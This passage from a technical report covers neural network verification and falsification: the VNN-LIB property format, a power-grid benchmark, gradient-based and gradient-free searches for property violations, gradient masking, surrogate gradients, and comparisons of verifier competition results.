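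DNNF accepts fewer properties than the algorithm allows, because it requires the input condition to be a box or a union of boxes, with separate lower and upper bounds for each input. It fully supports 13 of the 17 existing benchmarks and part of two others. The unsupported properties include limits on changes to an image's brightness or contrast, and a limit on how much the noise may differ between neighbouring pixels.

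### Reducing verification to reachability

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz, 2023) proves a related result for verifiers. It covers any property that can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" (a quantifier-free formula of linear arithmetic). For networks that contain piecewise linear functions, sigmoidal ones or both, every such verification problem reduces to a reachability problem. Since reachability is a special case of verification, the two problems are equivalent.

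The construction adds one input, ε, to the network. It assumes that every variable in the formula is an input or output of the network. If the formula includes a hidden neuron's value, extra neurons that compute the identity function carry that value to the output layer.

The theorem means that a verifier does not need a separate method for each type of linear property if it can solve reachability problems on a sufficiently general class of networks, because a translator can convert each property into a reachability problem. However, earlier work had shown that even approximating the answer to a reachability problem is NP-complete for activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

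### The VNN-LIB format

Many current verifiers accept general linear properties directly, through VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file accompanies the ONNX file that contains the network. In version 1.0, names that begin with X refer to the network's inputs and names that begin with Y to its outputs. With steering as Y_0 and collision probability as Y_1, the core of a file for the DroNet rule could look like this:

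```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
; the same two lines for X_1 to X_39999
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_1 0.1) (<= Y_0 -5.0))
  (and (<= Y_1 0.1) (>= Y_0 5.0))))
```

The last assertion contains the same two disjuncts as the reduction, because a VNN-LIB file in the competition describes the counterexamples. The user therefore has to negate the property before writing it in the file. "Unsat" then means that the property holds, and "sat" means that the tool found a counterexample. If the user writes the rule itself by mistake, the tool will return "sat" for almost any reasonable network, since it only has to find one image on which the drone obeys the rule.

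*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four shortcomings of VNN-LIB 1.0. It has no formally defined syntax, so developers have implemented incompatible variants. It allows only one network, with one input array and one output array. It does not record whether the numbers are floating-point or real. And it has no formal definition of what a file means, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets a file correctly.

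Benchmark proposers have often worked around these limits by changing the network. In a competition benchmark about taxiing aircraft, the network's output must stay within a margin of a linear function of its input. In an explanation that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the proposers say that a limitation of VNN-LIB led them to add a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that evaluates the function. DNNF uses the same device to check conditions on inputs.

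### When the property adds new operations

The suffix in Shriver and colleagues' reduction uses only linear layers and ReLU, so a tool for ReLU networks can still process the result. A nonlinear property can require the tool to support more operations. The clearest example is ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark from the last section, whose property adds sigmoid, sine, cosine and squares to a ReLU network.

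The ReLU network predicts solutions to the AC optimal power flow problem, which concerns how to operate a grid's generators so that they meet demand within the grid's physical limits. Its inputs are the active and reactive loads, the two components of the demand for alternating current. The benchmark has four properties:

- At every node of the grid, the power supplied must balance the power that flows out along the connected lines.
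- The flow on each line must stay within the line's limits.
- Each generator's output must stay within its limits.
- The voltage at each node must stay within its limits.

The limits on generators and voltages are plain bounds, which VNN-LIB could express directly. The flow along a line is harder to express because it depends on products and squares of the voltages at the two ends and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the network file contains that calculation, and the property only requires the violations to stay below a tolerance for all loads in a region around a known feasible case.

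The result is a simple property on a difficult network, and the verifier checks a different file from the one a grid operator would deploy. A proof covers the predictor only if the proposers encoded the physics correctly, which the verifier cannot check.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe their work in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* as the first to support this verification problem. They introduced GenBaB, which applies branch and bound to many types of nonlinear function and is now part of α,β-CROWN. Of the 23 problems in the benchmark's 2023 version, projected gradient descent found a counterexample to one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without branch and bound, the same verifier proved only 16.

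Shi and colleagues also tried splitting only on the ReLU neurons, which proved 18 or 21 problems, depending on the rule for choosing which neuron to split. Splitting on the smooth functions and products as well proved just one problem more than the better ReLU-only version. With so few problems, a difference of one means little, but the result suggests that bounding the added operations, which a verifier still has to be able to do, mattered more here than splitting on them.

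In the 2025 competition the benchmark had 69 problems, and four of the seven tools obtained results on it. These are the figures that Kaulen and colleagues report under the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples, which allows no numerical tolerance:

| Tool | Reported as holding | Counterexamples | Share solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 91.3% | 100.0 |
| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 82.6% | 90.5 |
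| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 56.5% | 61.9 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 24.6% | 27.0 |

SobolBox came second, but its 54 "holds" answers rest on sampling and are not proofs, so its rank does not make it the second-best verifier for such networks. The competition awarded points for those answers because no other tool produced a valid counterexample. Among the sound methods, PyRAT came second, solving little more than half of the problems.

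The proposers chose the size of the input region and the tolerance partly by testing whether projected gradient descent could easily find a violation. This helps explain why the table has so few counterexamples, and it means the results can't be used to estimate how often such predictors violate the grid's constraints in general.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format was announced in December 2025. According to *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), a file can now refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs of each, and to their hidden layers. The file declares each network and the shape and type (for example, 32-bit floating point) of its inputs and outputs before stating any conditions. The standard also defines the mathematical meaning of a file, with a separate version of the definition for tools that treat the numbers as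 real.

Support for several networks removes one reason for merging them. Roy and colleagues object that with a merged file, the verifier checks something other than the files in use and cannot share bounds between copies of the same network. A version 2.0 file can instead declare that two networks are equal or have the same structure. The grammar also allows a single inequality to combine inputs and outputs, so the taxiing benchmark should no longer need its extra layers if the verifier supports such inequalities.

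Finding out whether it does should also become easier. The standard names subsets of the language that a verifier may support and defines a command for listing a verifier's capabilities. VNN-LIB's Solver Database installs each registered verifier, runs this command and records the output. The entries therefore depend on developers reporting their verifiers' capabilities accurately. Existing tools need updating before they can read the new format, and Daggitt's team supplies parsing libraries for it in several programming languages.

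Version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, namely addition, subtraction and multiplication, and still lacks sine and cosine. A new version of ml4acopf could state its squares and products in the property file, if a verifier accepted them there, but the network would still have to compute the trigonometric part of the power-flow calculation.

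## Searching for a violation with gradients

After a property reduction, a falsifier tries to lower the suffix value from the last section, which reaches zero when an input violates the property. Random changes lower it slowly when the input consists of thousands of numbers. A gradient shows how a small change to each of these numbers would affect the suffix value. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, produces all 40,000 slopes for a DroNet image with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

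### One step or many

Let f(x) be a score that rises as x gets closer to a violation. For a classifier, f is usually the loss, which training lowers and an attack raises. After a property reduction, f can be the suffix value with its sign reversed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

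x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of f with respect to each input. Taking the sign turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, so every input with a non-zero slope changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises f. (The method never differentiates this sign function, so its flatness does no harm.)

If f is linear, no other change of at most ε per input raises it more than this step does. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the small changes add up to a rise of εmn, which can be large for an image even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly on the steep middle part of the curve, which is nearly linear.

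Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇f(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and Π returns the result to the permitted region. If the region is a box, Π replaces any coordinate outside its limits with the nearest limit. PGD usually starts from a random point in the region, while the basic iterative method (BIM) takes the same kind of steps from a fixed point. Both methods suit a reduced problem, in which every input ranges from 0 to 1, because that region is the box that extends ε = 0.5 in each direction from the point where all inputs equal 0.5.

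A single gradient step can miss counterexamples that several steps find. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images altered by FGSM, which takes one step. The classifier then got 95.1 percent of FGSM-altered test images right, compared with 90.3 percent of unaltered ones, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0 percent. Counterexamples still existed, but the gradient at the starting image no longer pointed towards them.

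### What the slopes have to provide

The chain rule writes the gradient as a sum over paths through the network. In a network with two hidden layers, a path starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It contributes

w₁ · a′(z₁) · w₂ · a′(z₂) · w₃

where the w's are the weights along the path, the z's are the pre-activations of its two neurons, and a′ is the slope of the activation function. With weights 2, −1 and 3 and both slopes equal to 1, the path contributes −6. If either slope is 0, it contributes nothing, whatever the other factors are.

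An inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, so paths through it contribute nothing to the gradient, but paths through other neurons still can. If the network uses Sign throughout, no path contributes. A sigmoid's slope is never zero, but it is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers multiply a path's contribution by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth. Small gradients can still guide the search because the update rule uses only the gradient's sign, as long as the computed gradient is non-zero and has the right sign.

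A gradient search needs a gradient that exists at almost every input. At the inputs the search visits, the computed gradient must also be non-zero, and following it must lead towards a violation. The network doesn't have to be differentiable everywhere, since the search also works on ReLU networks, which aren't. Even when a function is smooth, the search can fail because the function is nearly flat over most of its range or because the gradient leads to a local peak below the limit.

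### Three searches on a small network

The network from the first section, N(x) = a(x) + a(1 − x) for x from −1 to 2, has two paths, with slopes that partly cancel:

N′(x) = a′(x) − a′(1 − x)

The minus sign appears because x enters the second neuron with weight −1. Suppose the property is N(x) ≤ 1.5, so the search should increase N, and the step size is 0.5.

| Activation function | Start | Slope at the start | Inputs visited next | Highest output |
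|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.25 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.75, −1 | 2 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | none | 1 |
| Sigmoid | −1 | 0.197 − 0.105 = 0.092 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.245 |

At x = −0.25 the first ReLU neuron is inactive, so its path contributes nothing to the gradient. The other path gives a slope of −1, so N increases as x decreases. The first step reaches −0.75, where the output is 1.75 and the property fails. The second would reach −1.25, but the projection moves it back to −1, where the output is 2.

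At x = 0.5 both ReLU neurons are active, but their contributions to the gradient cancel, so the search doesn't move. The same happens anywhere between 0 and 1, which is a third of the permitted region. From any start outside that interval, following the gradient leads outwards to a violation. Five independent random starts therefore all fail with probability (1/3)⁵, about 0.4 percent. Violations also take up a third of the region, so checking five random inputs without following the gradient would fail with probability (2/3)⁵, about 13 percent. A network with thousands of inputs could be flat over far more than a third of its region, and five starts might then be of little use.

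With sigmoid, the search climbs from x = −1 to x = 0.5 and stops because the slope there is zero. The output at this point is the true maximum, 1.245, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the property holds. If the limit were 1.2, the same climb would find a violation at x = 0, where the output is 1.231. With the limit at 1.5, the search ends as the stuck ReLU search did, with a zero gradient and no violation, so its result doesn't show whether it reached the true maximum or got stuck.

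### Saturated sigmoids

A sigmoid neuron is saturated when its pre-activation z is so far from zero that its output is almost exactly 0 or 1. Its true slope is still positive, but a computer may calculate it as 0. At z = 20, the true slope is about 0.000000002, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds sigmoid(20) to 1, so the usual formula, sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)), returns exactly 0. No gradient then passes through the neuron, just as none passes through a Sign neuron.

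Gradient-based attacks can fail when saturated activation functions make the gradient zero. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks with a penalty that pushed neurons into the flat parts of their activation functions, and found that gradient-based attacks mostly failed to fool these networks. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained small image classifiers with the same penalty and examined their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98 percent of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a normal network. For 97.9 percent of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged.

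Their remedy was to reduce the steepness of the sigmoids slightly while computing the gradient, which hardly alters the neurons' outputs but makes the slopes large enough to represent. They then tested the resulting images on the original, saturated network. For the saturated ReLU network, they scaled down the values in the final layer instead. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly:

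| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | FGSM with the corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, normal | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, normal | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be sure that the correction would also defeat the original networks. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) points out that saturation also has a real stabilising effect, since a neuron near 0 or 1 needs a larger change in its input before its output changes. That effect can't have given much protection in these experiments, since accuracy was 1.7 percent once the gradient was usable.

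Researchers call it gradient masking when counterexamples exist but the gradient doesn't help find them. Some designers have sought it deliberately. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes using a sigmoid or tanh in the last hidden layer and training the network so that this layer's outputs are close to their extremes and the gradients of the loss approach zero. Such a layer makes properties harder to check because it can hide violations without removing them.

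Masking can easily pass for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their own attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also list symptoms of a failing search:

- A single-step attack finds more counterexamples than one that takes many steps.
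- Random sampling finds counterexamples where the gradient search finds none.
- Enlarging the permitted region does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack still fails sometimes when it may change the input without limit.

These symptoms also appear with properties other than robustness. A user can tighten the output limit until some known input violates it, then start the search elsewhere and see whether it finds a violation. A test that needs even less computation is to compute the gradient at a few hundred random inputs and count how many are zero. If nearly all are, a failed search is very little evidence that the property holds.

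### Random restarts and other objectives

Restarting from new random points is the usual remedy for flat regions and local peaks. Mądry and colleagues measured its effect on a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained to resist PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
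| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Every increase in effort exposed more errors. The gains were modest, but a user who had stopped at one start of 40 steps would have judged the network safer than it was. In a separate test, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at many different local maxima of the loss, all with similar values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher ones could exist. This evidence comes from image classifiers and small regions around test images. The maxima may vary much more for a safety rule that covers every possible input.

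Restarts are also of little use when the network is flat almost everywhere, as the saturated sigmoid network was. Changing the quantity that the search increases helps more. Classifiers usually end in softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities and saturates when one score is much larger than the others. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the gradients of the softmax output were almost always zero on networks trained with defensive distillation, another proposed protection. Attacks worked again once they used the class scores instead of the probabilities.

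The same problem can arise in a reduced problem whose two outputs are the suffix value s and the constant 0. Softmax then gives the class "no violation" a probability of sigmoid(s). The standard classification loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its slope with respect to s is sigmoid(s) − 1. At s = 2 the slope is −0.12. At s = 20, which corresponds to steering that misses its limit by 20 degrees, the slope is so close to zero that 32-bit arithmetic typically rounds it to 0. The loss then has no usable slope, even though the suffix still does. Lowering s directly avoids this, as does rescaling the inequalities so that s stays small.

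Shriver and colleagues provide an example with DNNF that involves a related precaution. It uses PGD to search for a violation of a DroNet rule. The property file sets the steering limit at 0.087 radians and the limit for the collision output at −2.197 instead of 0.1. Since sigmoid(−2.197) ≈ 0.1, the rule evidently applies to the collision output before its final sigmoid. The two collision limits are equivalent because sigmoid is strictly increasing. Removing the sigmoid means that the search doesn't need gradients through a function that may be saturated, and it also removes an operation that a ReLU-only verifier would reject. In the published run, PGD found a violation in 0.69 seconds, or 2.3 seconds including the reduction.

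### Attacks compared with verifiers

Shriver and colleagues tested whether attacks on reduced problems find violations that verifiers miss. They ran five gradient-based attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, L-BFGS and DeepFool) and the random fuzzer TensorFuzz. The five verifiers were Reluplex, Planet, Neurify, ERAN and ReluDiff, which only compares pairs of networks. Each run had up to one hour, eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. PGD restarted from new random points until it found a violation or ran out of time, while the other four gradient-based attacks ran once, with default settings.

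The table counts the problems on which at least one tool of each kind found a violation:

| Networks | Problems | Falsifiers | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (self-driving car) | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DroNet (drone) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Across all falsifiers and benchmarks, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. This excludes failed searches, some of which ran for the full hour.

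On the small ACAS Xu networks, the verifiers did well and were often faster, though the falsifiers still found three more violations. Shriver and colleagues include one of these problems with their published code, which is to check that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores. PGD finds a violation in 2.6 seconds, while ERAN returns "unknown" after about the same time.

The large gaps in the table reveal little about activation functions, because none of the reasons Shriver and colleagues give for the verifiers' failures involves them. No verifier supported DroNet's residual connections. Reluplex could not process convolutions, Planet crashed on almost a fifth of the problems, and the version of ERAN they used could prove properties but not find violations. The verifiers could not run at all on a further benchmark of 291 problems that compared two image classifiers, because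 four of them did not support several paths through a network and ReluDiff accepted only fully connected layers.

Network size also limited the verifiers. Neurify found all 33 of their DAVE violations on the smaller of two networks, which has 10,277 neurons. It ran out of memory on the larger one, which has 82,669. The falsifiers' median time barely changed between the two, from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds, because a gradient step only requires running the network forwards and backwards.

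These verifiers date from 2017 to 2020, and current ones accept more structures and larger networks, so the counts can't be used to rank today's tools. The rules may also have favoured the falsifiers. Those for MNIST and DroNet cover every possible image, including those that look like noise. Ordinary training does nothing to enforce a rule on such images, so violations may have been common. The study does show that an attack can check a rule on a network that a verifier cannot load.

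It also reports mixed results for random restarts. On the DAVE networks, a single run of BIM found 74 violations, one more than PGD found with repeated random starts. PGD did best on the benchmark that compared two classifiers, and Shriver and colleagues suspect that its restarts were the reason. On that benchmark, BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz still each found violations that no other tool did. DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network but none on the larger one, possibly because its default settings did not suit the larger network. Shriver and colleagues recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first violation. The current version of DNNF makes this easier because it can run the attacks in the Foolbox library and several from CleverHans, which supplied PGD in the study.

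### Attacks on a stand-in for a physical system

More recent work applies these attacks to systems that are not neural networks. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) search for unsafe behaviour in simulated machines such as an automatic transmission and an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system. They treat each simulator as a black box, so they cannot compute its gradient. Their tool, FLEXIFAL, first runs the simulator many times from random starting conditions and trains a ReLU network to predict the machine's state from the starting condition, the control inputs and the time. It then passes the network and the safety rule to DNNF, which runs FGSM, BIM, DeepFool or PGD.

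A violation found in the network may not occur in the machine, so FLEXIFAL replays each counterexample in the simulator. If the machine stays safe, the tool excludes that input and searches again, until it finds a real violation or runs out of time. Each exclusion removes only a single point from a continuous region, so the next search could return a nearly identical input that is spurious for the same reason.

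Kundu and colleagues report that FLEXIFAL finds counterexamples that are hard to find by other means. Preparation takes up to 33.6 million rows of training data and up to 4.3 hours of training per network. They chose each network's size by trial and error, based on how often the network led to a real counterexample on a fixed set of problems, so its success on those problems may overstate how well it would do on new ones.

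The replay makes a reported violation as reliable as the simulator. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence here than in an ordinary attack, because the gradient may have failed or the network may have mislearned the machine's behaviour where the machine is unsafe.

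## Searching when the network has no useful gradient

A small correction restores usable gradients in a saturated sigmoid network, but a Sign layer has none to recover. A falsifier can instead use a surrogate gradient, estimate one by running the network on nearby inputs, or search without gradients. A surrogate gradient can point in the wrong direction, and the other two methods need more runs of the network as the number of input dimensions grows.

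### Where the gradient disappears

| Operation | Where it occurs | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Binarized networks, whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1 | Zero except at the jump |
| Rounding | Quantized networks, which compute with small integers | Zero between steps |
| Floor | Turning a number into an index or a category | Zero between steps |
| Argmax | Picking the largest of several scores | None, because the result is a position in a list |
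| Hard switch | One network selects which of several others to run | Correct for the selected network, but ignores the switch |
| Discrete inputs | Yes/no settings and categories | Usable, but leads to inputs that the property does not permit |

PyTorch returns zero gradients for Sign, rounding and Floor without a warning. An attack therefore runs to the end and finds nothing, as it might on a network that satisfies the property.

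A single Sign layer removes the whole gradient if every path from input to output passes through it. A residual connection around the layer lets some gradient through, but that gradient omits the layer's effect. Quantizing only the weights does not remove the gradient, because the weights are constants during the search, but the gradient disappears if the network also rounds values it computes from the input.

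A user can handle a hard switch without inventing a gradient for it by searching each choice separately. If a first network chooses among ten others, the user can run ten searches, each with a different one of the ten fixed. Each search adds to the property the condition that the first network chooses the fixed one, and the suffix from the property reduction can measure how far an input is from meeting that condition. This works as long as the number of possible choices is small.

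### Replacing the slope and keeping the output

Athalye and colleagues attacked networks that contain layers without a useful gradient, using a method they call backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack computes the output with the original network, but computes the gradient as if each such layer were a similar function that has a useful gradient. If the layer computes h(z) and the substitute is g(z), the attack uses h(z) for the output and g′(z) for the gradient.

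The simplest substitute is g(z) = z, whose slope is 1 everywhere. BPDA with this substitute is the straight-through estimator, which researchers were already using to train networks with jumps. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes a PyTorch library of attacks that lets a user wrap a layer and specify its substitute in one line of code.

Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer in both directions failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another. The method seems simpler because it yields an ordinary differentiable network. It probably does worse because the search is for violations of the substitute network, which the real one may not share. BPDA, by contrast, checks every step against the real network's output.

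Because each step is approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient search. It can also do worse where a true gradient is available. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), PGD with the true gradient always beat PGD with BPDA on image classifiers that imitate how the eye samples a scene, although the test used only two images, a panda and a frog. This favors trying the true gradient first and using a substitute if the true gradient is zero or fails.

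How much a substitute leaves out depends on the layer. Suppose a quantized network rounds values between 0 and 6 to 256 evenly spaced levels. Rounding then moves a value by at most 0.012, so the identity function is a close substitute. It is a poor substitute for Sign, which turns both 0.01 and 300 into 1. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the identity even more crudely, in an attack on a classifier whose input images are first cleaned by a diffusion model. Computing the exact gradient through that model takes too much time and memory, so the attack treats the entire cleaning process as the identity when computing gradients. Such an attack may fail because of the substitute.

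Other operations need substitutes with a different shape. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) discusses thermometer encoding, which represents a pixel's brightness as a row of zeros and ones, with more ones for brighter pixels. The attack can replace each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when it computes the gradient. Softmax is a natural substitute for argmax because it gives the largest score the largest share and changes gradually with the scores.

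### Five slopes for the same network

With Sign as its activation function, the small network from the first section computes N(x) = Sign(x) + Sign(1 − x) for x from −1 to 2. Suppose the property is N(x) ≤ 1. It fails for every x from 0 to 1, where the output is 2, and holds elsewhere, where the output is 0.

A search that starts at x = −0.5 should move right. The pre-activations there are −0.5 and 1.5. As before, the second neuron's slope counts negatively and the step size is 0.5:

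| Slope used for Sign | First neuron | Second neuron | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | No movement |
| 1 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | No movement |
| 1 within 1 of zero, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Violation at x = 0 |
| 1 within 0.25 of zero, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No movement |
| Slope of tanh | 0.786 | 0.181 | 0.606 | Violation at x = 0 |

The plain straight-through estimator fails at every starting point because its two contributions always cancel. Limiting the slope to a window around zero removes the contribution of the neuron that is far from its jump and keeps that of the neuron that is close. The right width depends on the starting point. From x = −0.5, any width of at least 0.5 and less than 1.5 works, but only a width of exactly 1 works from every start outside the violating interval. Using the slope of tanh also works from all these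 starts, because it gives the nearer jump more weight.

The choice of surrogate thus decides whether the search finds the violation, and a choice that works on one network can fail on another. The window of width 1 is a sensible first try because designers commonly train binarized networks with it. However, if a neuron adds 1,000 values of +1 or −1 with effectively random signs, the sum is typically about 32 in size and lies within 1 of zero only about 2.5 percent of the time. Unless a later operation rescales such sums, the window blocks the gradient at nearly every neuron. A user can avoid this by measuring the pre-activations on a few hundred inputs and setting the width to match.

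The violation at x = 0 also lies on a jump. This report defines Sign(0) as 1, but ONNX's Sign operation returns 0 there. An exported network would therefore output 1 at x = 0, which satisfies the property. A step of 0.6 would reach x = 0.1, where the network violates the property under either definition.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

A falsifier can also measure how the output changes when it moves the input. For each input coordinate, it runs the network once with that coordinate slightly higher and once with it slightly lower, then divides the difference in score by the distance. With n inputs, this method of finite differences takes 2n runs for one gradient, whereas backpropagation costs the equivalent of only a few. For a search of 40 steps, the totals are:

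| Network | Inputs | Runs per gradient | Runs for 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10 | 400 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 1,568 | 62,720 |
| Colour image of 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 24,576 | 983,040 |
| DroNet | 40,000 | 80,000 | 3,200,000 |

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) avoids the factor n by moving all the inputs at once. It draws a random sign δᵢ for each input and runs the network at x + hδ and x − hδ, where h is a small distance. The estimated slope for input i is

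[f(x + hδ) − f(x − hδ)] / (2hδᵢ)

Two runs thus give an estimate for every input, but each estimate is noisy because it includes the effects of all the other inputs. If f is linear and all n slopes have the same size, the typical error is about √n times the true slope, or 200 times for DroNet. Averaging 100 estimates reduces DroNet's error to 20 times the slope, and the sign is then correct for only about 52 percent of the inputs.

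Such an estimate is still useful. A step that moves 52 percent of the inputs the right way and 48 percent the wrong way gives about 4 percent of the rise that the true gradient would. The estimate takes 200 runs, compared with 80,000 for finite differences, so the search makes about 16 times as much progress per run. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation shows why a search can work with estimates that are mostly noise.

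If a network is piecewise constant and the probes are so close together that no neuron crosses its jump, the scores are identical and the estimate is zero. The probes must be far enough apart to cross some jumps, but if they are too far apart, the estimate reveals little about how the score changes near the current input.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), as attacks use them, draw k random directions u₁, …, uₖ from a normal distribution and average over them:

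gradient ≈ (1 / 2σk) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The distance σ sets how far the probes spread. The formula estimates the gradient of a blurred version of f, in which each value is the average of f over the surrounding inputs. Blurring turns a jump into a slope, so the estimate can be useful even where the true gradient is zero. In the Sign network at x = −0.5, the blurred slope is about 0.95 when σ = 0.5. When σ = 0.1, only about one probe in 3.5 million in a given direction reaches the jump at zero, so the search will almost certainly miss it.

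In this tiny network, any probe that reveals the jump into the violating interval is itself a violation, so the estimate adds nothing to random sampling. In a deeper network, a probe may flip a few hidden neurons and raise the score without reaching a violation, and the average can then indicate where to search next.

### Searching without slopes

Square Attack, a random search for images, needs no gradients. It changes a random square of pixels by the largest permitted amount, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats with gradually smaller squares. Squares suit images because neighbouring pixels affect the same parts of a convolutional network. Five aircraft measurements don't form a grid of pixels, so the search would have to change individual inputs instead.

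Other methods spread their samples over the whole permitted region. A Sobol sequence covers the region more evenly than random points, which leave gaps and clusters. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal intervals and draws one value from each. According to the paper, this can take a lot of computation in practice when the number of inputs is very large.

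SobolBox combines sampling with refinement. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developer's description of the 2026 version:

1. The tool extracts each input's limits from the property file and checks a first batch of Sobol points for violations.
2. If it finds none, it selects the regions where the sampled outputs are highest or lowest, on the premise that violations are most likely near the extremes.
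3. Particle swarm optimization searches these regions. It moves a group of points through the input space and draws each towards the best inputs found so far.
4. L-BFGS-B, a local method that respects the input limits, refines the results.
5. Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's decision and no scores, looks for violations close to the extremes.

L-BFGS-B uses gradients, which a black-box tool has to estimate from the network's outputs. On a Sign network, those estimates would usually be zero, so the tool would have to rely on sampling, the swarm and Sign-OPT.

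SobolBox returns "unknown" when more than 21,201 inputs can vary, because its Sobol generator doesn't support more dimensions than that. It therefore can't check a DroNet rule that covers every image. Sampling becomes much less effective well below this limit. For example, if a violation requires each of 30 inputs to lie in a particular third of its range, about one random point in 200 trillion qualifies.

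The 2026 results allow a rough comparison with SuperSimple, which runs a short PGD search and used the same type of machine. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in these three benchmarks, all of which use ReLU, so the total number of violations is known:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Violations | SobolBox | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 |
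| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 49 | 34 |

With five inputs, sampling and refinement did slightly better than a short gradient search. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, they missed more than two thirds of the violations, while PGD found them all. A usable gradient therefore helps a great deal even in a fairly small network.

SAT ReLU reverses the result because its inputs are effectively discrete. Each network encodes a logical formula, and each input stands for a variable that is either true or false. Inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, but a second output rises above zero unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which makes the combination invalid under the property. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ valid combinations, and PGD can follow a gradient to a point between them. The organisers marked 14 more of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect, some of which may have been almost valid.

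SobolBox now has a separate mode for such problems, which rounds its Sobol points to zeros and ones and then uses an optimizer designed for discrete choices. Unlike the main mode, this one never answers "holds" without proof. Kaulen and colleagues report that SobolBox found only 10 of the 50 violations in this benchmark in 2025. The discrete mode probably explains much of the rise to 49, although the developer also changed other parts of the tool.

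### Solving for the signs

A binarized network also permits an attack that treats the jumps as choices. Each Sign neuron has two possible outputs, so an integer-programming solver can represent it with a variable s that is 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 2s − 1, and two inequalities tie s to the pre-activation z:

z ≥ −M(1 − s) and z < Ms

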